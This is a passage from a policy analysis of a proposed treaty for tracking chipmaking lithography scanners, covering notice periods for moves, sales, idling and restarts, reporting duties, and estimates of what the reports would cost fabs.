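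*Relocation between sites.* The lead times are the same for domestic moves and exports because a scanner is as easy to divert on a road within a country as on the way to a customer abroad. There is a nuclear precedent in the eCFR's *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, which requires American companies to give 20 days' notice of both domestic transfers and exports.

The notice should also give inspectors the right to visit the places it names. Under the model nuclear agreement, IAEA inspectors may visit any packing or unpacking site named in a shipping notice. The same rule for scanners would let inspectors into a rented warehouse with no agreed annex if a scanner were stored there for a month.

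*Moves within a fab.* A monthly statement does not meet the second condition. If the nuclear deadline for monthly reports applied, a DUV scanner moved on the first of the month could be at an unrecorded address for about 60 days. The delay matters little if both buildings are listed in the fab's annex, because inspectors already have access to them and could find the machine by walking across the site. A building not listed in the annex would count as a separate site.

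An operator should report even a short move by the next business day if it takes the scanner into the special area around a company's most secret production line, where inspectors have less access.

Companies could also dismantle a scanner and ship it one module at a time. The nuclear rules add up split shipments, and a scanner treaty should similarly count the dismantling of a whole machine as one move, with notice due before the first module leaves.

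### Idling and reactivation

Reactivation needs earlier notice than idling because an idled scanner is already installed in its cleanroom and can be back in production before inspectors could react to a report. Suppose requalification takes three days for a DUV scanner and seven for an EUV one. The DUV scanner could make 10,000 chips within eight days of restart, but inspectors would need 15 days to get there. The EUV scanner could do so within nine days, and inspectors would need 19. A report sent at restart would therefore be too late, so the operator must give more than seven days' notice for the DUV scanner and more than ten for the EUV one.

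The schedule adds three days to the minimum for DUV scanners. It sets 20 days for EUV scanners, enough for inspectors to be present when the operator removes the seal. A stored scanner would need more time than an idled one because it has to be installed first, but its owner has never run it, so inspectors would want to see the crates before anyone opened them.

A late idling report does less harm than other late reports, because an idle scanner makes nothing and its registered address stays correct. Advance notice is seldom possible, because scanners often fall idle without anyone deciding to idle them.

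Early notice of idling can help because an idle scanner is easier to remove unnoticed, since its data link may be off and no wafers are waiting for it. Inspectors also cannot seal a scanner until they know it has stopped, and without a seal they have little chance of proving an unreported restart. The schedule therefore allows only five days to report an idle EUV scanner. With another 19 days for checks, inspectors could seal it within 24 days after the idle period ended.

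Chipmakers would object that demand can recover quickly and that every day of waiting costs them sales, but much of the wait could overlap with work they have to do anyway. During the notice period, the operator could bring in staff, order parts, clean the machine and bring it to temperature, but could not process wafers. A fab that expected an upturn could also give notice before it was certain and withdraw it if the orders did not come.

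Forecasts would help the inspectorate plan for these restarts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must declare what each Schedule 1 production facility expects to do in the coming year, at least 90 days before that year begins. Fabs could send a similar list of the moves, shutdowns and restarts they expect. The list should not be binding, since that would encourage fabs to include every possibility.

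### Who reports to whom

Notifications should mainly go from the operator to its national authority, which then passes them to the inspectorate. The national authority can make notification binding, penalise companies that fail to notify and correct obvious mistakes. In its guide on providing information, the IAEA recommends giving all safeguards duties to one authority, though some governments divide them. A government that left scanner sales to its export-control office and idling to its industry ministry could easily pass on only part of a machine's history.

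This route adds five days of forwarding time, which could be avoided if the company's online form went to the national authority and the inspectorate at the same moment. The authority could still correct the report later. Checking a DUV scanner would then take 10 days instead of 15, which would raise the five-day rule's margin from two days to seven. Some governments would resist because they want to see a report before foreigners do. As a compromise, the form could send the inspectorate only the serial number, address and date at once, and the rest later.

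Sellers and buyers should report separately, each through its own national authority. Their deadlines can differ. Under an American rule on spent nuclear fuel, published in the eCFR, the sender reports by the close of the next working day and the recipient within ten days. Ten days would be too long for a DUV scanner. If the buyer's report arrived on the tenth day after a short journey and inspectors took another 15 days, they would reach the new address on day 25, three days after the limit.

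Scanners may also pass through third countries. The nuclear model agreement does not make a government responsible for material merely because the material crosses its territory. Under the same rule, if a scanner were transferred between planes in Dubai, the seller's national authority would remain responsible for it until the buyer's took over. The UAE would not have to report anything, though its customs officers might be able to provide evidence.

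Dealers, warehouses and leasing companies should also have to report. The American chemical rules are similar. According to CustomsMobile's copy, anyone who exports or imports a Schedule 1 chemical must give notice, but only "declared" facilities face routine inspections. A broker who keeps two scanners in crates may never need a full annex, but he would still have to notify the registry.

A separate report from the vendor (the manufacturer or whichever firm services the machine) would cover what the other two routes miss, especially relocations, where one company controls both ends of the move, and scanners whose owners have reported nothing. The vendor would send a short notice when it booked a job to dismantle, install or restart a scanner, and a list every three months of the machines it had serviced. It would not have to disclose anything about yield or throughput.

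The inspectorate should not show vendors the operators' reports, because a vendor could copy them instead of checking its own records. Vendors would also need legal cover, because a service firm that reported on its customers voluntarily might lose them to one that did not. The treaty should therefore place the same reporting duty on every firm. Vendor reporting is weakest for older DUV scanners, which the owner's staff can maintain, and in countries where the only service firm belongs to the same group as the fab.

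A standard form would keep these reports comparable. The IAEA's template has model forms for exports and imports, and New START had a numbered form for each kind of event. One of those forms, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, let a government raise questions about a new kind of weapon it thought the other side had developed. Scanner inspectors would need a similar form, because a country might build a machine that isn't on any list of models.

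### Emergencies, cancelled moves and late notices

An earthquake, flood or fire can force an operator to move a scanner the same day. The operator should then report the move online or by telephone before the machine leaves, giving its serial number, the new address and the reason. Inspectors would miss the dismantling, but they could still reach a DUV scanner at its new address by day 15, a week before it could have made 10,000 chips.

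This exception should cover only moves to a registered site in a treaty country. It should also require an event that an outsider can confirm, such as a flood. A customer's rush order would not qualify. The American nuclear rules let the NRC approve a shorter notice period for a particular shipment, but a flooding fab cannot wait for approval. It should be free to move its scanners first, and the inspectorate could judge the reason afterwards.

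If the treaty covers individual modules, replacement parts need an exception like the one for saxitoxin. The supplier would report a new light source by the time it shipped and give the serial number of the broken one.

Operators could abuse the exception for emergency moves if its use were kept secret. The nuclear model agreement requires the IAEA's director general to report to the Board every arrangement that limits inspectors' access in unusual circumstances. If the head of a scanner inspectorate had to tell all the parties about each emergency move, without giving the address, they would soon notice a country that claimed emergencies unusually often.

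Companies will also cancel and postpone moves. One NRC rule requires notice at least ten days before a nuclear shipment starts, with the route, the carriers and the estimated date of entry into each country, and it provides for later amendments. Scanner notices should work the same way, but with a limit on how long a company can postpone a move. Otherwise, a company could file a notice for every scanner it owned and then move one whenever it liked.

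A notice of a move should lapse 14 days after the planned date. A company that changed the move to an earlier date would still have to give the full lead time, counted from the day it amended the notice. A company that cancelled a move would have to report this by the planned date, and inspectors could visit to confirm that the scanner was still there.

How a late notice is handled should depend on whether the scanner has already moved. If it has not, the company would have to wait out the full lead time before dismantling it, so the late notice would delay the company's own move. If it has, the company would report at once and inspectors would go to the new address. The US register gives companies five business days to correct an error they discover themselves, and a scanner treaty could waive the penalty for a first mistake on the same terms. Without some leniency, a manager who found an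 old unreported move would have good reason not to report it.

Repeated lateness is more serious. Under the nuclear model agreement, how promptly a government sends its reports is one of the criteria for deciding how often to inspect. The scanner inspectorate could apply the same criterion to companies as well as governments. More frequent visits would be a mild penalty that needed no vote, and inspectors would spend more time where the registry was least reliable.

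### Advance notice or a report afterwards

Requiring advance notice makes an unreported move illegal from the moment it starts. A customs officer who finds a scanner in crates can look up its serial number, and if no notice has been filed, the shipment is already a breach. If the company had five days after departure to report, the same shipment would be lawful until the fifth day, when the scanner could already be on another continent. Only advance notice lets inspectors identify and seal the machine before it travels and leaves time to stop a sale to a country outside the treaty.

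It also makes it harder to fool inspectors who count stored machines. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. A crated scanner would be easy to borrow, and under a five-day rule a company could show inspectors the same scanner in one warehouse on Monday and in another on Thursday without yet breaking any reporting rule.

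One argument for reporting after the event is that the report records what happened, whereas an advance notice describes a plan and has to be amended, and the amendment processed, each time the plan changes. Later reports also cannot hold up a factory, and they give competitors, thieves and hostile governments no advance information about where a valuable machine will be. On the assumptions above, a report five days after departure already satisfies the second condition for both machines. If the inspectorate has too few people to attend most moves, advance notices would achieve little more than later reports.

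The choice between advance notice and a later report depends on whether inspectors can still correct a false or missing report after the event. They cannot do so after an export outside the treaty, because they may have no access to the scanner, or after a restart, because the scanner produces chips too soon. Both events need advance notice, even if inspectors attend very few of them. A sale that leaves the scanner in place, a move within a site and the idling of an older machine can all be reported afterwards.

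The choice between advance notice and a five-day report is closest when a DUV scanner moves within one country. A five-day report is just quick enough if installation takes ten days, but nobody outside the industry has confirmed that figure. Owners usually book such moves well ahead, so requiring 20 days' notice should seldom delay them. The treaty should therefore start with advance notice and allow the parties to relax it for a particular country.

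The nuclear system has a similar arrangement. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, longer detection times may be acceptable in a country where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. A country could qualify for the five-day rule for domestic DUV moves if its sellers, buyers and vendors had filed matching scanner reports for several years and its fabs had passed their inspections. It would return to advance notice if the reports stopped matching.

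## What the reports would cost chip factories

Chip factories already log what each scanner is doing, because an unused machine costs them money. They could write the treaty's reports cheaply from those logs. Waiting out a notice period and revealing business plans to outsiders would cost them far more.

### How fabs log a scanner's time

The standard method is E10, a specification that SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, first published in 1986. E10 divides a machine's time into six states, and a machine is always in exactly one of them.

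| E10 state | Example for a scanner | Should it count towards idling? |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Printing wafers for sale | No |
| Standby | Ready to print, but no wafers are waiting | Yes |
| Engineering | Printing test wafers for an experiment | No |
| Scheduled downtime | In for its planned service | Yes |
| Unscheduled downtime | Broken | Yes |
| Non-scheduled time | Switched off while the fab is shut | Yes |

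The last column is a suggestion for a treaty and not part of E10. Engineering time should not count towards idling because the scanner is still exposing wafers, and inspectors may want to know what is on them.

Not all fabs apply the labels the same way. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, from a company that sells software to fabs, recommends logging time as downtime if production could not have used the machine, even when engineers were working on it. An operator hiding a stopped scanner could instead log months of "engineering". A safer test is whether the scanner exposed any wafers that day. SEMI's *E RAMP standard updated* describes a revision of E10 that added measures of use such as the pulse count of a DUV scanner's laser, which is harder to dispute than a label.

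Some of this logging needs no staff, because under a companion standard, E116, the machine itself tracks whether it is idle, busy or blocked. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E116* defines "idle" as ready and waiting for work. Fab software then translates these states into E10 terms. In Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, idle becomes standby, busy becomes productive and blocked becomes unscheduled downtime. The three states alone cannot distinguish a planned service from an experiment or a holiday shutdown.

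Under E116, a scanner is idle whenever it waits for the next batch of wafers, even if only for a few minutes. A treaty that used this definition without a minimum duration would require a report for every such pause. Fabs' uptime figures would not show which scanners are idle, because INFICON counts standby and engineering time as uptime along with productive time. A scanner that had been ready for a month without printing a wafer would show 100% uptime.

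### How many reports

A simple formula gives the number of reports a year:

*reports = 2N(t + r + i)*

N is the number of scanners, and t, r and i are the shares transferred, relocated and idled each year. Each event produces two reports. The seller and the buyer both report a transfer, both sites report a relocation, and the operator reports once when a scanner goes idle and again before it restarts.

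Suppose that each year 2 percent of ASML's 314 working EUV machines change owners, 3 percent move and 5 percent go idle. At two reports per event, that makes 2 × 314 × 0.10, or about 63 reports a year.

The DUV fleet is much larger, and its size is less certain. An undated ASML document, *Strengthening our customers’ trust*, puts the number of ASML machines in customers' fabs at more than 6,000. That fits the figure of more than 5,000 at the end of 2022, since the company sold 680 new lithography systems in 2024 and 2025 alone. Subtracting the EUV machines leaves about 5,700. Some of these are too old to matter for AI chips, and the count leaves out other manufacturers' scanners. With the same shares, the 5,700 machines would produce 1,140 reports a year.

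Sales figures give some support for the 2 percent. ASML sold 38 used systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025. If it bought each one back first, each counts as two transfers, which makes 76 and 54 transfers, or between 0.9 and 1.3 percent of the DUV fleet, not counting sales between fabs. ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* says that the company has refurbished and resold well over 500 machines of that older family. It built about 1,900, so counting two transfers per resale gives nearly 2 percent a year over 30 years. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for relocations or idle spells, so the other two shares are guesses.

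The share due to idling reports depends heavily on how long a scanner must be idle before the factory has to report it. In the table, each scanner is assumed to stop for more than a day four times a year, twice for its six-monthly service and twice for breakdowns or lack of work. An assumed 5 percent of scanners stand unused for more than 30 days, and 2 percent for more than 90.

| Idle threshold | Idle spells per scanner per year | EUV reports | DUV reports | Both |
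|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 2,540 | 46,200 | 48,700 |
| 30 days | 0.05 | 63 | 1,140 | 1,200 |
| 90 days | 0.02 | 44 | 800 | 840 |

A one-day threshold would produce nearly three times as many reports as the US register of radioactive sources receives, and about half of them would describe routine servicing. A 30-day threshold looks better than a 90-day one, which would eliminate only about 360 more reports a year worldwide and under which a scanner could stand unsealed for three months while the registry listed it as working.

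The formula leaves out new machines. ASML sold 300 in 2025, and the seller and buyer would each report every sale, adding 600 reports. The 48 EUV scanners ASML shipped that year would account for 96 of these, more than the 63 for the whole existing fleet. The number will grow, because the company plans to build at least 60 EUV machines in 2026 and to have capacity for at least 80 a year after that, according to Jacobs in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*.

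The schedule proposed above would also require confirmation when a scanner leaves and when it arrives, which doubles the reports on each transfer or move. With those confirmations and the new machines, the total comes to about 3,000 reports a year.

A treaty that covered only immersion scanners would require far fewer reports. Researchers at the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimate that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. At the assumed shares, those scanners would require about 69 reports a year.

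### The paperwork

US agencies have to estimate how long their forms take to fill in. Two of the systems described above therefore have published figures.

| Report | Time per report |
|---|---|
| Radioactive source, online | 5 minutes |
| Radioactive source, paper or emailed form | 9 minutes |
| Schedule 1 chemical, advance notice | 10 minutes |
| Reports under the chemical export rules | 33 minutes |
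| Schedule 1 chemical, annual declaration | 10.6 hours |

The first two figures come from the NRC's 2026 statement on its source-tracking form. The ten-minute and 10.6-hour figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025). The 33-minute figure comes from a 2024 Federal Register notice, and the Federal Register's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2018) gave 36 minutes for the same rules.

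A scanner report needs serial numbers for the main modules, two addresses and several dates, so 33 minutes is a more sensible guess than five. At that rate, 3,000 reports take 1,650 hours. The Bureau values an hour at $56.52, the salary of a mid-level federal employee, which puts the cost for the whole industry at about $93,000 a year. The NRC uses $317, the rate it charges for its own staff's time, which raises the total to about $523,000. The true cost probably lies between the two. Even the higher figure is less than the loss from five hours of downtime on one scanner, at the €2,000 a minute used earlier.

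Official estimates can be badly wrong. The NRC's *Summary of Information Collection Request* (2005) forecast 2,587 responses a year for the source register, and the agency now counts 17,824, about seven times as many. The current statement also gives two figures for batch uploads, which report many transactions in one file: 480 a year in the text and 3,279 in the table. Using the lower figure would cut the total of 2,181 hours by about a third. Even if the scanner estimate were seven times too low, the paperwork would cost between $650,000 and $3.7 million a year across all fabs in the treaty.

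Periodic declarations would take each fab longer than reports of single events. A fab with 30 scanners would file about nine event reports a year, which would take five hours in total. Two half-yearly declarations would take 21 hours, at the rate for chemical declarations of 10.6 hours each. Letting fabs tick a "no changes" box would save little time. The Bureau introduced such a form for some chemical plants and estimates that it saves 12 minutes out of more than five hours, because the time is spent gathering the facts rather than typing them. Sending each fab its existing entries to correct, as the NRC's online system does, should save more.

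The scanner form should also be short. When the NRC built its register, it added 97 optional fields, such as package and shipping numbers, for companies' benefit. No company has ever used any of them, and the NRC keeps them only because its contractor would charge to remove them.

Inspections cost companies more than notices. Chemical companies report spending an average of $11,928 on each inspection, which would pay for nearly 400 scanner reports at the lower wage. The registry would cost more than both the reports and the stock checks. The NRC spends about $3.4 million a year running its system, five times its estimate of companies' reporting costs. Governments would have to cover the equivalent cost for scanners.

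### Waiting out a notice period

Giving notice of a planned move or sale costs little. Most of the expense falls on fabs that must wait to restart an idled machine.

At €2,000 a minute, 20 days of waiting would cost €57.6 million, but this overstates the loss because ASML's figure of thousands of euros a minute is for a fault in a busy fab, and the fab has already managed without an idled scanner for a month. The price of the machine gives a lower estimate. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* prices the NXE:3800E, a current EUV model, at roughly $180 million. If its owner writes that off over five years, each day costs about $99,000 whether or not the scanner runs, and 20 days cost just under $2 million.

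Only part of the notice period is a real delay, because the operator needs some of it to prepare the machine:

*extra delay = lead time − preparation time*

If an EUV scanner needs a week of cleaning, heating and repairs before its first test wafer, 20 days' notice adds 13 days of waiting. That wait costs $1.3 million on the lower estimate and €37 million on the higher one. If 5 percent of 314 machines were idled each year, there would be about 16 such restarts, costing roughly $20 million to €600 million a year in total. The range is too wide to be much use in a negotiation, but even its lower end is about 40 times the higher estimate for all the paperwork.

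The cost of waiting to restart a scanner depends on whether the fab has orders it cannot fill. Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that in October 2026 demand for lithography machines looked likely to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, and customers were already trying to secure orders for 2030. Each day's wait costs more in such a market, but there should also be fewer restarts, because few owners would leave an EUV scanner unused for a month while their rivals queued for new ones. The restart rule would probably cost most at the end of a slump, when many idled machines come back at once and the inspectorate is busiest.

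### Disclosure of business plans

An outsider can learn something about a company's business from each of the four events. One idle scanner means little, but ten in the same building suggest falling output. A notice that a company is moving scanners to a new site reveals an expansion, possibly before its shareholders know.

ASML treats its customers' plans as sensitive. It does not disclose when customers are due to receive the machines they have ordered, according to *Lithography systems*, a German news report by heise online. It has also stopped publishing its breakdown of new orders by type of customer, according to a later heise online report. Chips from a new production line take more than a year to reach shops after a scanner arrives, so a competitor who saw a delivery notice would have that long to cut prices or sign up customers.

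The American systems protect such information fairly well. Each company on the source register can see only its own entries. Commercial secrets in the chemical reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, the government must tell a company before releasing any, and officials and inspectors can face penalties for leaks. The OPCW also requires security clearances for staff who handle such secrets.

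A scanner inspectorate could copy all of this, but more of the people reading its data would have reason to misuse it. Governments now treat chipmaking as a national contest, and the inspectorate would presumably recruit staff from the countries with the largest fabs. A national authority might also be tempted to use what it learned about a foreign company's plant to help a favored domestic company. The best protection is to collect less data. A notice needs the machine's identity, its old and new addresses and the date, but not the reason for the move, the customer or the planned output.

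### Ways to cut the burden

Since delay and disclosure cost more than paperwork, a measure that only shortens the forms is worth little.

*Blanket notices.* A company emptying an old fab of 12 scanners over six months could list all the serial numbers in one notice from each site, instead of filing 24 notices. That would save about 12 hours of work, worth less than $700 at the lower wage. The main benefit is that the company would not have to start a new notice period each time a date slipped. But inspectors would lose the exact dates and might have to choose between staying at the fab and missing the machines they most wanted to see. A customs officer who found one of the 12 in crates would also have to assume that the shipment was legal, wherever it was really going. A treaty could accept blanket notices for moves within one country if the company confirmed each machine a few days before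 dismantling it. Each export should still require its own notice.

*Automatic status feeds.* A fab's computers could send the inspectorate a daily yes or no on whether each scanner had exposed any wafers. This feed would replace reports of idling, so the inspectorate could use a short threshold without requiring 48,700 reports. It could also shorten the wait before a restart, which is the main cost. Under the schedule's assumptions, an EUV scanner needs nine days after a restart to make 10,000 chips, and a DUV scanner needs eight. If the feed went directly to the inspectorate, inspectors could set out after a day's processing and arrive on the eighth day, just soon enough for the EUV scanner. A day or two of notice would give the same margin for the DUV scanner.

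The feed is the most intrusive of these measures. A raw pulse count would let anyone who knew the process estimate the fab's daily output, so a yes or no on whether the scanner is printing is safer. But the operator controls the computers that send the feed, and could send "no" while the scanner was printing. Inspectors would have to compare the feed with the scanner's own counter on each visit, and treat a lost connection as a reason to visit. EUV scanners would need a separate count, because they make light from tin droplets rather than with the type of laser that SEMI's measure covers. The feed also doesn't show who owns a scanner. Fabs should be free to refuse it and accept the full notice period instead. Many would probably refuse at first, given how little they let even ASML's engineers carry into a cleanroom.

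Exempting moves within a fab would save little paperwork, because the schedule already puts such moves in monthly or half-yearly lists. Leaving them unreported would let a company buy a scanner for a fab that makes older types of chip, then move the machine or its key parts to a more advanced fab. The Center for Technology & Statecraft has warned of this, according to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The two fabs may be neighbours on a large site, so the exemption should cover only moves within or between buildings that make the same class of chip. The center also gives the example of a company shipping half-finished wafers between fabs without moving the machines, which no rule about scanners would catch.

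*Longer periods for older machines.* About 1,800 of ASML's PAS 5500 machines are still in use, and none of them is an immersion scanner. Excluding them would remove 360 of the 1,200 yearly reports from the existing fleet and spare many small chipmakers with no connection to AI. But a machine's age is a poor guide to what it can do, because ASML may upgrade a PAS 5500 to a newer model or convert it to a different wavelength when refurbishing it. The treaty should set periods by model and require a report whenever a conversion moves a scanner into a stricter class.

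The NXT:1980i, the model that most worries the Washington researchers, makes up about 270 of the 343 immersion scanners in their estimate. Chinese fabs began importing it in the late 2010s, so a rule based on age would soon relax the controls on the machine they most need to cover. The researchers do give one reason to extend the reporting deadline modestly. They estimate that a single NXT:1980i in a well-equipped Chinese fab could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips, or their equivalent, a year. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take up to five weeks, but the schedule is based on five days, the time needed at the machine's theoretical limit. If engineers confirmed the slower rate, a report a week or two after a domestic move would still be early enough for this model.
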